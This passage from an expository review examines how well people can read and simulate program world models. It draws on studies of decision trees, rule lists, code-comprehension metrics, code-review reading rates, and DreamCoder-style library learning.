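Although the tree was much larger, the students were at least as accurate with it as with the rule list, and the overall difference was statistically significant (p = 0.02). One question about the rule list required them to see that only its first three lines mattered for patients who took arthritis medication. 65% answered it correctly, compared with 91% for the corresponding question about the tree. Irrelevant branches in a tree are visibly separate from the path, whereas a reader of the rule list has to work out that the later lines can never apply to these patients.

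The comparison has some weaknesses, because the researchers were testing their own method, the two models contained different rules, and each question had to be adapted to its model. Their second test used a policy for balancing a pole on a moving cart, and compared a 15-node tree with a rule set instead of a rule list. The tree had no statistically significant advantage in this test, as one would expect if the order of the rules had caused the earlier difficulty, but three questions are too few to confirm that explanation.

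The diabetes tree was also a diagram, while the rule list was text. When Yuan and colleagues varied only the display of rule sets, people read the rules much faster if conditions on the same feature were lined up in columns. Replacing written values with graphical symbols gave a smaller gain in speed, and neither change reduced accuracy. Conditions in ordinary code are rarely lined up this way.

Other comparisons disagree about which form is best. Lage and colleagues report that in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (2011), a credit-scoring study by Huysmans and colleagues, users preferred decision tables and were more accurate with them. Yuan and colleagues describe two studies with different results. In one, on investment strategies, trees supported decisions better than a hierarchical table. In the other, structured if-then-else text did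 better than both trees and tables when people had to find the conditions that led to a given action. The best form seems to depend on the task, and ranking the forms by size alone would not predict these results.

Such experiments may make it possible to choose a readable tree. In *Optimizing Decision Trees for Enhanced Human Comprehension*, researchers taught people to use decision trees to identify suspected cases of cancer, and found that comprehension was correlated with characteristics of the tree. They trained a model to predict comprehension from those characteristics and used it to select trees for a second task, on Crohn's disease. People understood the selected trees better and classified cases more accurately.

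### One policy as a tree, a program and text

The closest comparison of programs with trees comes from an experiment on a simulated self-driving car. *Specifying and Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Policies through Simulatable Machine Learning* (Tambwekar, Silva and colleagues, 2021) first reported the experiment, and *Towards Reconciling Usability and Usefulness of Explainable AI Methodologies* (Tambwekar and Gombolay, 2023) describes it more fully. The explanations described the car's policy, which selects an action in each situation, rather than a world model.

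Each of the 231 online participants received the same policy in one of four formats: a tree diagram, a program of if-else statements, text that followed the tree closely, or a simplified and indented version of that text. The comparison therefore isolates the effect of format better than the diabetes experiment did. The policy was tiny, because Tambwekar and colleagues took the tree from a collection people had made by filling in a 15-box form. It had at most seven tests and eight outcomes, with three tests on its longest path.

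Participants first watched a one-minute video of the car on a highway. They then saw four clips of eight seconds each and chose the car's next actions from five options. Finally, they repeated the four predictions with the explanation in front of them. They also rated their confidence in each answer, which the researchers converted to a number from 0.2 to 1. The main score was

score = Σᵢ c₂ᵢδ₂ᵢ − Σᵢ c₁ᵢδ₁ᵢ

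where i runs over the four clips, the subscripts 1 and 2 mean before and after the explanation, c is the confidence, and δ is +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. A participant who was wrong about a clip with confidence 0.6 and then right with confidence 0.8 gained 0.8 − (−0.6) = 1.4 points.

The researchers estimate that people with the tree got about 1.3 more of the four predictions right than people with the simplified text, and 1.1 more than people with the other text. On the main score, the tree did better than the simplified text by 2.5 points, and the program did better by 1.4. This suggests that the tree was easier to use than the program, but neither report includes a direct test of the tree against the program on prediction. The estimates come from a statistical model that also accounted for participants' backgrounds, and they don't show how much any particular reader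 would gain.

Only 46 of the 231 participants reported any experience of computer science. The more experience participants had, the better trees and programs did relative to text, both in prediction and in ratings of usefulness. Participants rated the program harder to use than every other format, and one called it "functionally useless". The program had at most seven tests, so its length is unlikely to have been the main problem. Many participants weren't used to reading code. A programmer who maintains a world model is more like the 46 with experience, so the average results probably understate how well such a reader would do with a program of this size.

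### Plausible rules and correct predictions

Participants in the driving experiment rated the simplified text more useful than the tree or the program, although they predicted the car's actions less well with it. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) found a similar mismatch when 20 people answered questions about how teams of software agents coordinated their tasks. They did better with a new kind of summary than with side-by-side graphs of each agent's behavior, but their ratings showed only a limited preference for the summary. The researchers suggest that people may have liked the graphs because they resembled familiar flowcharts.

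Such mismatches matter for the evidence in favor of larger models. Lage and colleagues cite work by Allahyari and Lavesson (2011) and by Elomaa (2017) in which larger models were sometimes more interpretable. People can also find longer rules more plausible than shorter ones. "Patients over 50 who smoke and have high cholesterol are at high risk of diabetes" may sound more convincing than "patients over 50 are at high risk", because the extra conditions seem like reasons. But applying the longer rule takes three checks instead of one, and it can't cover more patients than the shorter one.

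To simulate a model correctly, a reader has to follow even its implausible rules, the ones that don't fit what the reader believes about the world. In the diabetes tree, a diagnosis of a fungal nail infection lowered the predicted risk for patients over 50 with high cholesterol. Anyone who relied on medical common sense would predict the wrong output. A physician told Bastani and colleagues that patients with such diagnoses had probably seen a doctor in the past year, and that the doctor might already have advised them on diabetes. The model had learned a real pattern in the data, but acting on it could have denied preventive care to people who needed it.

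Implausible rules can therefore help a reader find errors, if the reader notices them. Plausible rules can make errors harder to find, as with the reasonable but false rule that the agent in the grid program needs the key to reach the right-hand column.

Longer explanations can still improve understanding. Lage and colleagues describe a study of recommendation systems by Kulesza and colleagues (2013), in which more complete explanations helped people form an accurate picture of how the system worked. A short world model may be easy to simulate because it leaves rules out. A reader of WorldCoder's model of Montezuma's Revenge could correctly predict that the model lets the player fly, but would then be wrong about the game.

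### Many variables over many steps

Of these results, the difficulty with rule lists applies most directly to program world models, because the grid program and the models from Mind-Studio also depend on the order of their tests. In the diabetes experiment, about a third of a group of programmers failed to see which lines of a short if-then-else program mattered for one kind of patient. A programmer could easily make the same mistake with a 100-line world model.

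The estimates of reading time are harder to apply to synthesized programs. The longest rule sets that Lage and colleagues used to measure the effect of length had 10 lines, whereas PoE-World's model of Montezuma's Revenge has more than 4,000. At one second per line, 4,000 lines would add over an hour to each question, but the experiment doesn't show that the time per line stays constant as programs get longer. It could fall if the reader can skip whole sections, or rise if the reader loses track of what earlier sections do.

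World models also require more predictions. A tree for diabetes gives one answer per patient, but a world model has to predict every variable in the state at every step of a plan. Suppose a state has 10 variables, each variable takes 6 tests to predict, and a plan has 10 steps. A reader who simulates the whole plan by hand must do 10 × 6 × 10 = 600 tests, which takes 20 minutes at two seconds each. The table shows the reader's chance of finishing without a mistake if they get 99% or 99.9% of tests right and mistakes are independent.

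| Prediction | Tests | No mistakes at 99% | No mistakes at 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One variable, one step | 6 | 94% | 99.4% |
| Ten variables, one step | 60 | 55% | 94% |
| Ten variables, ten steps | 600 | 0.2% | 55% |

These accuracies are only illustrative, but they show how a reader who does very well on single predictions can be almost certain to make a mistake somewhere in a long plan. An early mistake can also affect every later step. In the grid room, suppose the agent starts at (0, 1) without the key and goes down, up, right and right. A reader who forgets to set `has_key` to True at the first step still gets the agent's position right for two steps. At the third, the reader wrongly predicts that the door blocks the agent, and after the fourth, the reader still places the agent at (0, 1), while the program places it at (2, 1). The experiments on rule sets could not detect such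 errors, because each question concerned a new alien and no answer depended on an earlier one.

A real program may need far fewer than 600 tests. In the grid program, three `if` statements determine all three variables at once, so ten steps take at most 30 tests. Many variables stay the same from one step to the next, and a reader who cares about only one variable can ignore any others that don't affect it. In Montezuma's Revenge, though, what happens to the player can depend on where the skull is, so a reader who wants to follow the player may have to follow the skull too.

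A reader with a computer can also run the program and get all ten steps without mistakes. This is usually sensible if the reader only needs a prediction. But each run gives the result of only one plan. To answer a question about all plans, such as whether the agent can ever get past the wall without the key, the reader would have to run every possible plan or understand the code.

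## How length and structure affect people's reading of code

Experiments on ordinary code can show how much trouble loops and changing values cause readers, which experiments on decision trees and rule sets can't. In most experiments on code, researchers ask students or programmers what a short piece of Java or Python does. The results apply to world models only by analogy, since the code usually does something other than predict an environment, but a person reading a program world model also has to follow loops, branches and variables.

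### Reading line by line and reading from a guess

*An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity as a Measure of Source Code Understandability* (Muñoz Barón, Wyrich and Wagner, 2020) describes bottom-up reading, in which a programmer goes through the code line by line, groups lines into meaningful chunks, and combines the chunks into an overall plan. In the grid program, the line that looks up `dx` and `dy` and the line that adds them to the position form one chunk, which finds the square the agent would enter. The wall and door tests form another, which checks whether the agent may enter it.

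In top-down reading, the reader guesses what the program does, then looks for familiar cues, often called beacons, that confirm or refute the guess. Someone who has written grid games sees `WALLS` and a pair of offsets, guesses the rest in seconds, and reads on mainly to check. Programmers usually read this way when they already know the code or the type of code. Arvan, De Silva and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Code Comprehension Proxies*, cite eye-tracking research in which experts jumped between the relevant parts of a program, whereas novices tended to read it in order.

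Top-down reading requires some knowledge of the environment. For example, one of PoE-World's programs sets seven vertical velocities (−6, −7, −4, 0, 2, 6 and 9). Anyone who knows platform games can recognize a jump, because the player rises (the negative values) and then falls. They can check this guess by adding the numbers, which sum to 0, so the player lands at the height where the jump began. In an environment with unfamiliar physics, a reader would have no such guess to check.

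The program also has to work in a way the reader recognizes. An expert player of Montezuma's Revenge knows what a good model should predict, but probably doesn't expect the prediction to come from a weighted product of hundreds of small programs. Knowing the game doesn't help this reader find the code responsible for a given movement. A synthesis algorithm that keeps whatever fits the data doesn't favor the code structures programmers know, and without them the reader has to go back to reading line by line.

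Readers' guesses about what a program does can also mislead them. In *What Makes Code Hard to Understand?*, Hansen, Goldstone and Lumsdaine (2013) asked 162 people who knew some Python to predict the exact output of ten programs of 3 to 24 lines. One program filtered two lists of numbers, printed the results, and then printed the numbers common to the two original lists. In 22% of the answers, the last line instead gave the numbers common to the filtered lists. One participant said afterwards that this had seemed the logical next step. Hansen and colleagues report that people with more Python experience made this mistake more often (they print the threshold as p < 0.5, presumably a misprint for 0.05). A reader of the grid program who has seen many grid games might similarly assume that it stops the agent at the edge of the room.

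### Loops, changing values, distance and nesting

Hansen and colleagues gave participants slightly different versions of the same program, so their results show what a small change in the code can do. One program was a loop like this:

```python
for i in [1, 2, 3, 4]:
    print("The count is", i)

    print("Done counting")
```

The last line is indented, so it belongs to the loop and runs four times. Python ignores the two blank lines, but 59% of answers treated the last line as if it came after the loop when they were present, compared with 15% when they were absent. Experience made no significant difference. World models often loop over objects, and a blank line before the last statement of such a loop could lead a reader to think that a rule applies once instead of to every object.

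Another program tested whether people could tell when a value changes. It set a variable to 4 and passed it to four functions whose names suggested adding one or doubling. Each function changed only its own copy and returned nothing, so the variable stayed at 4. If they had changed the variable itself, it would have ended at 22. About half of the participants answered incorrectly, though people with more Python experience were less likely to answer 22. The grid program would have the same fault if someone moved the line `has_key = True` into a separate function and forgot to return the new value. The code would still appear to pick up the key, but the agent would never have it.

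Hansen and colleagues also had people read a program with three short functions, defined either in the order they were used or in a different order. Defining them out of order added an estimated 21 seconds, and this delay shrank by about 7 seconds with each year of Python experience. The functions were only a few lines apart. In a long world model, the code that sets a variable may be thousands of lines from the code that uses it, and the experiment did not test distances that long.

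Evidence on nesting depth, the number of loops or tests that enclose a line, comes mainly from correlations. Hansen and colleagues did not vary nesting depth between versions of the same program. Muñoz Barón and colleagues describe Kasto and Whalley's analysis of a first-year Java exam, in which students did worse at tracing a program's output when its blocks were more deeply nested. Nesting did not correlate significantly with their scores on questions that asked for an explanation in plain English. This would make sense if a tracer has to keep every enclosing condition in mind, while someone who recognizes the code's purpose can explain it without doing so. For a world model, nesting might then matter more for predicting the next state than for stating a general rule. But the exam programs were at most one or two methods (functions that belong to a class) long, and deeply nested programs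 may have been harder for other reasons.

### What code metrics predict

A code metric is a number that software computes from the text of a program. The simplest is the number of lines. Another, cyclomatic complexity, is the number of independent paths through the code. For a function whose only branches are `if` statements, it equals the number of `if` statements plus one.

Cognitive Complexity is a newer metric that the software company SonarSource introduced in 2017 specifically to measure how hard code is to understand. It has three rules:

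1. Constructs that merely shorten the code, such as a method that stands for several statements, add nothing.
2. Every break in the top-to-bottom flow adds 1. This includes each `if`, each loop and each sequence of logical operators such as `and`.
3. A loop or test inside another one adds a further 1 for each level of nesting.

The grid program's transition function has three `if` statements and one `and`, none of them nested, so its Cognitive Complexity is 4. The same tests can also be written in nested form:

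```python
if new not in WALLS:
    if new != DOOR or has_key:
        if new == KEY:
            has_key = True
        return (new[0], new[1], has_key)
return state
```

This version makes the same predictions, but its tests count 1, 2 and 3, and the `or` adds 1, for a total of 7. Its cyclomatic complexity is still 4.

Scalabrino, Bavota and colleagues (2019), in *Automatically Assessing Code Understandability*, tested 121 metrics, including line counts, cyclomatic complexity, nesting, documentation quality and the reader's experience. Fifty students and 13 professional developers each read up to eight methods from a set of 50, taken from ten Java systems. They could look up related code and search the web before clicking a button to say whether they had understood the method. If they said yes, the code disappeared and they answered three questions about it.

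No metric correlated more than weakly with any measure of understanding. Scalabrino and colleagues had 73 metrics left after removing near-duplicates, and 51 of them showed no correlation with any of the measures. Combining metrics in a statistical model raised the best correlation with correct answers to 0.37, but the researchers judged the predictions too inaccurate to use. Time was even harder to predict, and the best combined model reached a correlation of only 0.18.

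Muñoz Barón and colleagues had more success with Cognitive Complexity, which was not among the 121 metrics. They pooled data from ten experiments with 427 pieces of code and about 24,000 human evaluations. The table compares their average correlations with the strongest ones that Scalabrino and colleagues found for single metrics. A metric of difficulty should correlate positively with time and negatively with correct answers and with readers' ratings of how understandable the code is.

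| Metric | Time | Correct answers | Readers' own judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest single metric in Scalabrino and colleagues | 0.11 (regularity of the spacing of conditionals) | −0.16 (shared vocabulary between parts of the method) | −0.13 (length of the longest line) |
| Cognitive Complexity in Muñoz Barón and colleagues | 0.54 | −0.13 | −0.29 |

The correlation for shared vocabulary has the opposite sign from what the researchers expected. They thought a more coherent method would be easier to understand.

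The gap between 0.54 and 0.11 overstates the advantage of Cognitive Complexity. Muñoz Barón and colleagues first averaged the results for each piece of code, which removes most of the differences between readers. Scalabrino and colleagues correlated their metrics with individual evaluations, which depended slightly more on the reader than on the method being read. They also used Kendall's coefficient, which tends to give smaller numbers. On the scale of the pooled results, their 0.11 would be about 0.17. The pooled experiments also varied widely, with a correlation with time of −0.03 in one and 0.94 in another.

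The weak correlations also don't show that length is harmless. Scalabrino and colleagues chose methods of about 30 to 70 lines, to avoid trivial and very complex ones. Within that range, the nature of the task can easily matter more than 20 extra lines, but that can't be assumed to hold when comparing a model of 100 lines with one of 4,000.

### Why difficult code can take longer without causing more errors

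Muñoz Barón and colleagues suggest, much as Lage and colleagues did for rule sets, that people who find code difficult keep working on it until they are confident of the answer. Difficulty would then increase the time they take but leave their accuracy about the same.

This only works if readers notice the difficulty. Three levels of nesting are easy to see, so a careful reader slows down. But readers who took the blank lines in the counting loop to mean that the loop had ended had no reason to spend more time on it. The blank lines changed neither the number of statements nor the structure of the code, so Cognitive Complexity would be the same with or without them. A metric based on visible structure is therefore likely to predict reading time better than mistakes.

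Correct answers also depend on knowledge that a metric can't measure. In their experiment, Scalabrino and colleagues asked participants, among other things, what a name in a method meant and why the method used an external component. A reader could follow every branch of the method and still be unable to answer either question.

Recent attempts to predict how well people understand code have had mixed results. *A Replicated Study on Factors Affecting Software Understandability* (2025) repeated an earlier experiment on the same code, with bachelor's students instead of master's students, and did not confirm the earlier link between code metrics and understanding. Other earlier work had found that code was somewhat harder for people to understand when it produced more false warnings from verifiers, which are tools that try to prove that a program is free of certain errors (a correlation of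 0.23). *Verifier Warnings Do Not Improve Comprehensibility Prediction* (De Silva, Kellogg and Chaparro, 2026) found that adding the number of warnings to existing models didn't significantly improve their predictions.

Models seem to be better at predicting which of two pieces of code people will find easier to understand than at predicting how understandable a single piece is. De Silva, Kellogg and Chaparro (2026), in *From Absolute to Relative Code Comprehensibility Prediction*, trained models for both tasks on Java code and also tried two LLMs without task-specific training. They measured each model against simple baselines, such as always giving the most common answer. Models that scored a single piece often failed to beat the baselines, and the best average improvement was 33.4%. Models that compared two pieces beat them in 96.8% of cases when predicting the average judgment of many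 readers, but did so less consistently for individual readers. A tool of this kind might help someone choose between two versions of a world model, but it couldn't show that either is readable in practice, because the easier one may still be too hard to understand.

### Looking readable and being understood

Scalabrino and colleagues give an example of four short lines of Java that create a web client, fetch a cookie, log it and attach it to a request. The names are clear and the lines are simple, so readability metrics and most programmers would call the code readable. But someone who doesn't know the library can't tell whether the call that fetches the cookie might return nothing or cause an error. Similarly, a line in a world model that calls `resolve_collision(player, skull)` looks readable, but the reader can't predict anything from it without knowing what the function does.

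People also misjudge their own understanding. In 440 evaluations from that experiment, reanalyzed by De Silva and colleagues, participants said 304 times that they had understood the method. They answered all three questions correctly in only 77 of those cases, about a quarter, and at most one correctly in 89. The questions also tested background knowledge, so these figures probably exaggerate how badly people misread the methods. A clearer case comes from interviews with five experienced developers, three of whom said they had understood a method for processing characters. When asked to describe it precisely, one of the three realized he didn't know why it contained a loop.

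Ratings of structure are limited evidence of how readable code is, because developers can disagree about the same code. One developer thought the same method's nested tests were easy to follow because the conditions were simple and the blocks short, whereas another said the nesting made the method hard to understand.

Ratings are also easy to influence. In *The Mind Is a Powerful Place*, Wyrich, Preikschat and colleagues (2020) showed two groups of master's students the same three Java methods, each with an invented score for how hard it was to understand. The scores suggested easy code to one group and hard code to the other. They strongly affected the students' own ratings, but apparently not how quickly or accurately the students worked out the methods' results. In the same way, calling a world model "interpretable" could raise people's ratings of it without helping them use it.

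Arvan and colleagues compared ratings with other measures of difficulty. Five senior software engineers ranked eight pieces of Java by how hard they were to understand, discussed their disagreements anonymously, and revised their rankings until they mostly agreed. Then 44 students worked on the same code. The time students took to predict an output from a given input had a correlation of 0.86 with the engineers' ranking, compared with 0.50 for students' ratings of how hard the code was to understand. Results from questions about the surface of the code, such as whether a certain constant appears in a condition, matched the ranking least. The correlation was −0.21 for time and −0.37 for accuracy, so students tended to do better on these questions when the engineers considered the code harder. The exact values are uncertain because the study used only eight pieces of code. Still, predicting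 an output is the closest of these tasks to predicting a world model's next state, so the time it takes is a more promising measure than a rating.

### How long 100 and 4,000 lines might take

The experiment on Java methods gives one estimate of reading speed. Participants who said they understood a method took 143.4 seconds on average, and De Silva and colleagues give the average length of the methods as 37.86 lines, excluding comments and blank lines. That is about 3.8 seconds per line, or 950 lines an hour. This is too fast to count as careful reading, since only a quarter of these readers then answered every question correctly.

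Reading rates are slower in code review, in which a programmer checks someone else's code for errors. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* recommends reviewing fewer than 500 lines an hour, and 200 to 400 lines at a time. A blog post by Conley quotes a review study in which people who read fewer than 400 lines an hour were better than average at finding defects. When reviewers read more than 450 lines an hour, they found fewer defects per line than average in 87% of cases. An older industry guideline is about 200 lines an hour. This evidence is not very strong, because the case study has ties to a vendor of review tools, and fast reviewers may have found fewer defects partly because they were reading simpler code. The table applies these rates to the lengths of the two models of Montezuma's Revenge.

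| Reading rate | 100 lines | 4,000 lines |
|---|---|---|
| 950 lines an hour (until readers say they understand) | 6 minutes | 4.2 hours |
| 500 lines an hour (upper limit for review) | 12 minutes | 8 hours |
| 400 lines an hour | 15 minutes | 10 hours |
| 200 lines an hour | 30 minutes | 20 hours |

A careful reading of the 4,000-line model would thus take 8 to 20 hours, spread over at least ten sittings of no more than 400 lines each. The reader would have to remember the early parts while reading the later ones.

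These figures assume that reading time per line doesn't depend on the program's length. That may be too optimistic, because parts of a program interact. A model with 300 small programs has 300 × 299 / 2 = 44,850 pairs. If 1% of these pairs affect each other's predictions and a reader needs one minute to work out each interaction, that adds about 7.5 hours, which nearly doubles the estimate at 500 lines an hour. Doubling the number of programs would double the reading time but roughly quadruple the number of pairs. In PoE-World, the weights make this harder still, because more than two programs can affect one prediction.

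The estimate may also be too high. Once a reader has understood one of PoE-World's four nearly identical hard constraints, the other three should take much less time. One developer interviewed by Scalabrino and colleagues said that repetition and alignment help the brain skip code it doesn't need to read, but he also said that he had to check whether a series of similar lines all used the same argument. Near-copies save time only if the reader can trust that the differences don't matter, or can find them quickly with software that compares text.

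Readers also get faster with practice. The students in the experiment by Arvan and colleagues spent about 16 seconds less on each successive piece of code, with no significant loss of accuracy. The researchers attribute this to growing familiarity with the tasks, and someone reading several hundred similar programs would probably speed up too.

Few questions require reading the whole world model. Someone who wants to know why the player falls off a ladder can search for every program that sets the player's vertical velocity and ignore the rest. If those programs total 400 lines, reading them takes an hour or two at code-review speed. Searching works less well for general questions, such as whether the player can ever reach the key without passing the skull, because the reader doesn't know in advance which rules are relevant.

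### From short snippets to a whole model

The findings about particular constructs are the most likely to carry over to world-model programs. A world model can contain the same loop with a misleading blank line, and a reader has to understand that loop correctly to predict the next state. The blank line might have a smaller effect on someone who can run the code, and a larger effect on someone who has already read hundreds of loops that day. The percentages are specific to the experiment's participants and programs.

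Results about length carry over less well to synthesized world models. WorldCoder's model of Montezuma's Revenge has fewer than 100 lines, so it is not much longer than the longest method in the experiment by Scalabrino and colleagues, which had 75 lines. PoE-World's model is more than 50 times as long as that method. Cognitive Complexity has a similar limit, because each of PoE-World's small programs would get a low score, and the sum of those scores would still leave out the weights that determine how much each program counts.

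About 90% of experiments on code comprehension from 2010 to 2019 included students, according to a survey that Arvan and colleagues cite. Professionals who maintain a world model would probably read ordinary code faster and more selectively than students. But part of that advantage comes from recognizing familiar kinds of program, so it should shrink when the environment is strange or the code has an unusual design. Hansen and colleagues found that even in a very small program, experienced programmers slowed down more than beginners when the plus sign was used first to add numbers and then to join text.

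## Learned libraries: shorter programs, more definitions to learn

PoE-World's four nearly identical hard constraints could each call one of two shared functions. If each function took 12 lines and each call took one, the total would fall from about 48 lines to 28. But someone who only wanted the rule for ladders would have to read 13 lines instead of 12.

Library learning automates this kind of rewriting by finding fragments that recur across a set of programs and turning them into library functions that the programs can call. *DreamCoder* (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2020) describes the best-known system of this kind and calls the knowledge in its libraries interpretable. The paper's experiments measure how many problems the system solves and how quickly, and its main text reports no test with human readers.

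### How DreamCoder builds a library

DreamCoder starts with a set of problems from one field, such as list processing, and a few built-in operations called primitives. Each problem consists of examples of inputs and outputs. The system then repeats three phases, which Ellis and colleagues call waking, abstraction and dreaming:

1. **Solve.** The system tries programs in order of how likely a neural network considers them, until it runs out of time. It keeps up to five working programs for each problem.
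2. **Compress.** It rewrites these programs in equivalent forms, looks for fragments they share, and adds the function that shortens the whole set most. It goes on adding functions until none of them helps.
3. **Train the search.** It trains the neural network to guess which functions will solve a given problem. Half of the training problems are ones it has already solved, and it makes up the other half by running random programs written with the library.

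New functions can call older ones, so the library grows in layers.

The rewriting in the second phase matters because two programs can share an idea without sharing much text. Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2021), in *DreamCoder*, a later conference paper on the system, illustrate this with two problems, doubling every number in a list and subtracting one from every number. In Python, the first solutions would look like this:

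```python
def double_all(numbers):
    if numbers == []:
        return []
    return [numbers[0] + numbers[0]] + double_all(numbers[1:])

def subtract_one(numbers):
    if numbers == []:
        return []
    return [numbers[0] - 1] + subtract_one(numbers[1:])
```

Both functions change the first number, then call themselves on the rest of the list. DreamCoder can rewrite them so that the change itself becomes an input:

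```python
def apply_to_all(change, numbers):
    if numbers == []:
        return []
    return [change(numbers[0])] + apply_to_all(change, numbers[1:])
```

Doubling every number is now written `apply_to_all(lambda x: x + x, numbers)`, where `lambda x: x + x` is a small function that doubles its input. Programmers know `apply_to_all` as `map`, which many programming languages include, so a reader who already knows `map` has almost nothing new to learn. There are about 10¹⁴ ways to rewrite the original programs within the limits the researchers set, and DreamCoder stores them in a graph with about a million nodes.

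A library helps the search much more than it helps a reader. Ellis and colleagues estimate the difficulty of the search as roughly b^d, where b is the number of likely functions at each point in a program and d is the program's size. Suppose a library raises the number of likely functions from 10 to 20 and shortens a program from 8 calls to 5. The number of possibilities falls from 10⁸ = 100 million to 20⁵ = 3.2 million, about 31 times fewer. A reader has three fewer calls to follow but may have ten more functions to learn, so the shorter program can be harder for a newcomer to read.

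### What the compression objective counts

In the compression phase, DreamCoder looks for the library L that minimizes

size(L) + Σₓ size(ρₓ rewritten with L)

where x runs over the problems and ρₓ is a program that solves problem x. Size here means description length in bits. A program to which the current library gives a probability of 1/8 has a length of −log₂(1/8) = 3 bits, so calls to common functions cost less than calls to rare ones. The 2021 version multiplies the total size of the library functions by a number λ and adds a penalty that grows with the number of functions. A higher λ makes long definitions more expensive and so favors a smaller library. A person who had to learn the library might want a high λ, but nothing in the objective measures what people find hard.

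*Top-Down Synthesis for Library Learning* (Bowers, Olausson and colleagues, 2023) introduced Stitch, a tool that runs the compression phase 1,000 to 10,000 times faster than DreamCoder's algorithm, using about a hundredth of the memory. Stitch looks for the function that makes the whole set of programs smallest after rewriting. Roughly, it scores each function by its size multiplied by the number of places where the programs can use it, so a large function that fits only one place scores badly, as does a tiny one that fits everywhere.

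Suppose eight programs each contain the same 12-token fragment, where a token is a name, number or symbol. The eight copies take 8 × 12 = 96 tokens. If a library defines the fragment once, in 12 tokens, and each program calls it in 3, the total is 12 + 8 × 3 = 36. This saves 60 tokens, but how much effort it saves a reader depends on how many of the programs they read and whether they remember the definition.

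| Programs read | Tokens without the library | Tokens if the reader learns the definition once | Tokens if the reader looks it up every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 15 | 15 |
| 2 | 24 | 18 | 30 |
| 4 | 48 | 24 | 60 |
| 8 | 96 | 36 | 120 |

Someone who reads a single program reads 3 extra tokens. Someone who remembers the definition has read fewer tokens in total from the second program on, but someone who has to look it up each time never saves any. The table also counts all tokens as equally hard. A definition used in eight programs is usually more general than any of the fragments it replaces, so it may take more thought. If each token of the definition took twice as much effort, the reader would save effort overall only from the third program on.

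By this count, a function that the programs use only once always increases the total, so adding one never improves compression. Programmers often write such functions to separate one step from the next. In the grid program, for example, a programmer might put the wall and door tests into a function called `blocked`, even if the program called it only once. Compression favors repeated code, which may not be the code a person would put in its own function.

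The example that Bowers and colleagues use to explain Stitch shows how far apart the two can be. It has three short arithmetic programs, written with each operator before its inputs:

```
λx. + 3 (* (+ 2 4) 2)
λxs. map (λx. + 3 (* 4 (+ 3 x))) xs
λx. * 2 (+ 3 (* x (+ 2 1)))
```

The best library function for these programs is `fn0`, which multiplies two numbers and adds 3. With `fn0`, the first program becomes `λx. fn0 (+ 2 4) 2`. If we count only operators, names and numbers after each λ and its variable, the three programs shrink from 25 symbols to 19. The definition's body, `+ 3 (* α β)`, takes 5, so the total falls by only one, to 24, but the reader has to learn an operation with no common name or obvious purpose. The example is deliberately tiny. In a larger set of programs, `fn0` would save many times the symbols its definition adds, but the operation would be no more familiar.

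Compression can also make a function more general than the idea it resembles. DreamCoder started with little more than recursion and a few operations from the 1959 version of the language Lisp, and learned to solve 20 introductory programming problems. One function in its library, which Ellis and colleagues label "count down", takes a function f and a number n, and counts down from f(n), stopping just before n. If f doubles its input and n is 3, the result is 6, 5, 4. Most people would expect counting down from 3 to give 3, 2, 1. To find out what f is for, they would have to read the definition, which relies on another learned function, which relies on a third.

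Other functions in DreamCoder's libraries match ideas that people already have. Given numerical examples of 60 physical laws and mathematical identities, the system learned 93% of them. It built functions for vector sums, inner products and a general inverse-square law, which it used for both gravity and electrostatic force. A physicist could recognize these quickly. The drawing library had functions for polygons, circles and spirals, and the tower-building library had functions for arches and staircases. Ellis and colleagues identified these functions by inspecting the libraries. They knew the problems and the notation, so this doesn't show that someone new to either would recognize the same functions.

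### Inside a five-call sorting program

After six rounds of learning, Ellis and colleagues' system DreamCoder took less than ten minutes of search to find a program that sorts a list of numbers. The program makes five function calls. Written with only the primitives, it would make 32, and the researchers estimate that finding that version by brute-force search would take more than 10⁷² years. They write that the short program "reads naturally" as taking the n-th largest number for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Taken literally, this would put the largest number first, so sorting in ascending order would require the n-th smallest instead.

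The function that finds the n-th number is four layers deep in the library, and it relies on two other learned functions, one that filters a list and one that finds the maximum. It may not be obvious how a maximum can help to find a small number. This Python version shows one way to do it with a filter and a maximum:

```python
def nth_smallest(numbers, n):
    kept = []
    for x in numbers:
        smaller = [y for y in numbers if y < x]
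        if len(smaller) < n:
            kept.append(x)
    return max(kept)

def sort_list(numbers):
    return [nth_smallest(numbers, i + 1) for i in range(len(numbers))]
```

To find the second-smallest number in [9, 2, 7, 1], the function counts how many numbers in the list are smaller than each one, and keeps those with a count below 2:

| Number | Smaller numbers in the list | Count | Kept? |
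|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 2, 7, 1 | 3 | no |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| 7 | 2, 1 | 2 | no |
| 1 | none | 0 | yes |

The numbers left are 2 and 1, and their maximum, 2, is the right answer. The method works because the filter keeps the n smallest numbers, and the largest of those is the n-th smallest. A reader who expected the function to compare and swap numbers would first have to work this out, and might think the call to `max` is a mistake.

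The method is also slow to follow by hand. Each call compares every number with the whole list, so four numbers take 4 × 4 = 16 comparisons. Sorting the list takes four calls, or 64 comparisons, not counting those needed to find each maximum. Insertion sort, which places each number in turn among those already sorted, needs at most 6. For ten numbers, the figures are 1,000 and 45. A computer does either in an instant, so the difference would matter only to a person tracing the steps.

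Readers rarely need to trace a function they can trust. Anyone who knows that `nth_smallest` does what its name suggests can read `sort_list` in seconds and correctly predict its output for any list. This is the main advantage of a library, and the 32-call version lacks it. But readers first have to learn what each function does, and DreamCoder makes this hard. It doesn't give its functions descriptive names, and it writes them in lambda calculus, a notation of nested functions that many programmers don't read fluently.

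Readers also have to trust the function on unusual inputs. If a program calls the Python version to get the tenth-smallest number in [9, 2, 7, 1], every number passes the filter and the function returns 9. If it calls the function for the zeroth-smallest, nothing passes and Python halts with an error. Sorting never makes either call, so the examples used to synthesize the sorting program would not reveal this behavior. A world model might call the same function with a number taken from the state, and a reader would have to open the definition to learn what happens when that number is zero or larger than the list's length.

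### Deep libraries and near-duplicates

The number of definitions a reader has to look up depends on how the functions in a library rely on one another. *Learning of Generalizable and Interpretable Knowledge in Grid-Based Reinforcement Learning Environments* (Eberhardinger, Maucher and Maghsudi, 2023) compares the libraries that two systems learned from the behavior of agents trained to move through a grid maze or play small versions of the Atari games Asterix and Space Invaders. The programs imitated short stretches of this behavior, so they represent parts of a policy rather than a world model. Like world-model programs, though, they look up squares, compare objects and branch on the result.

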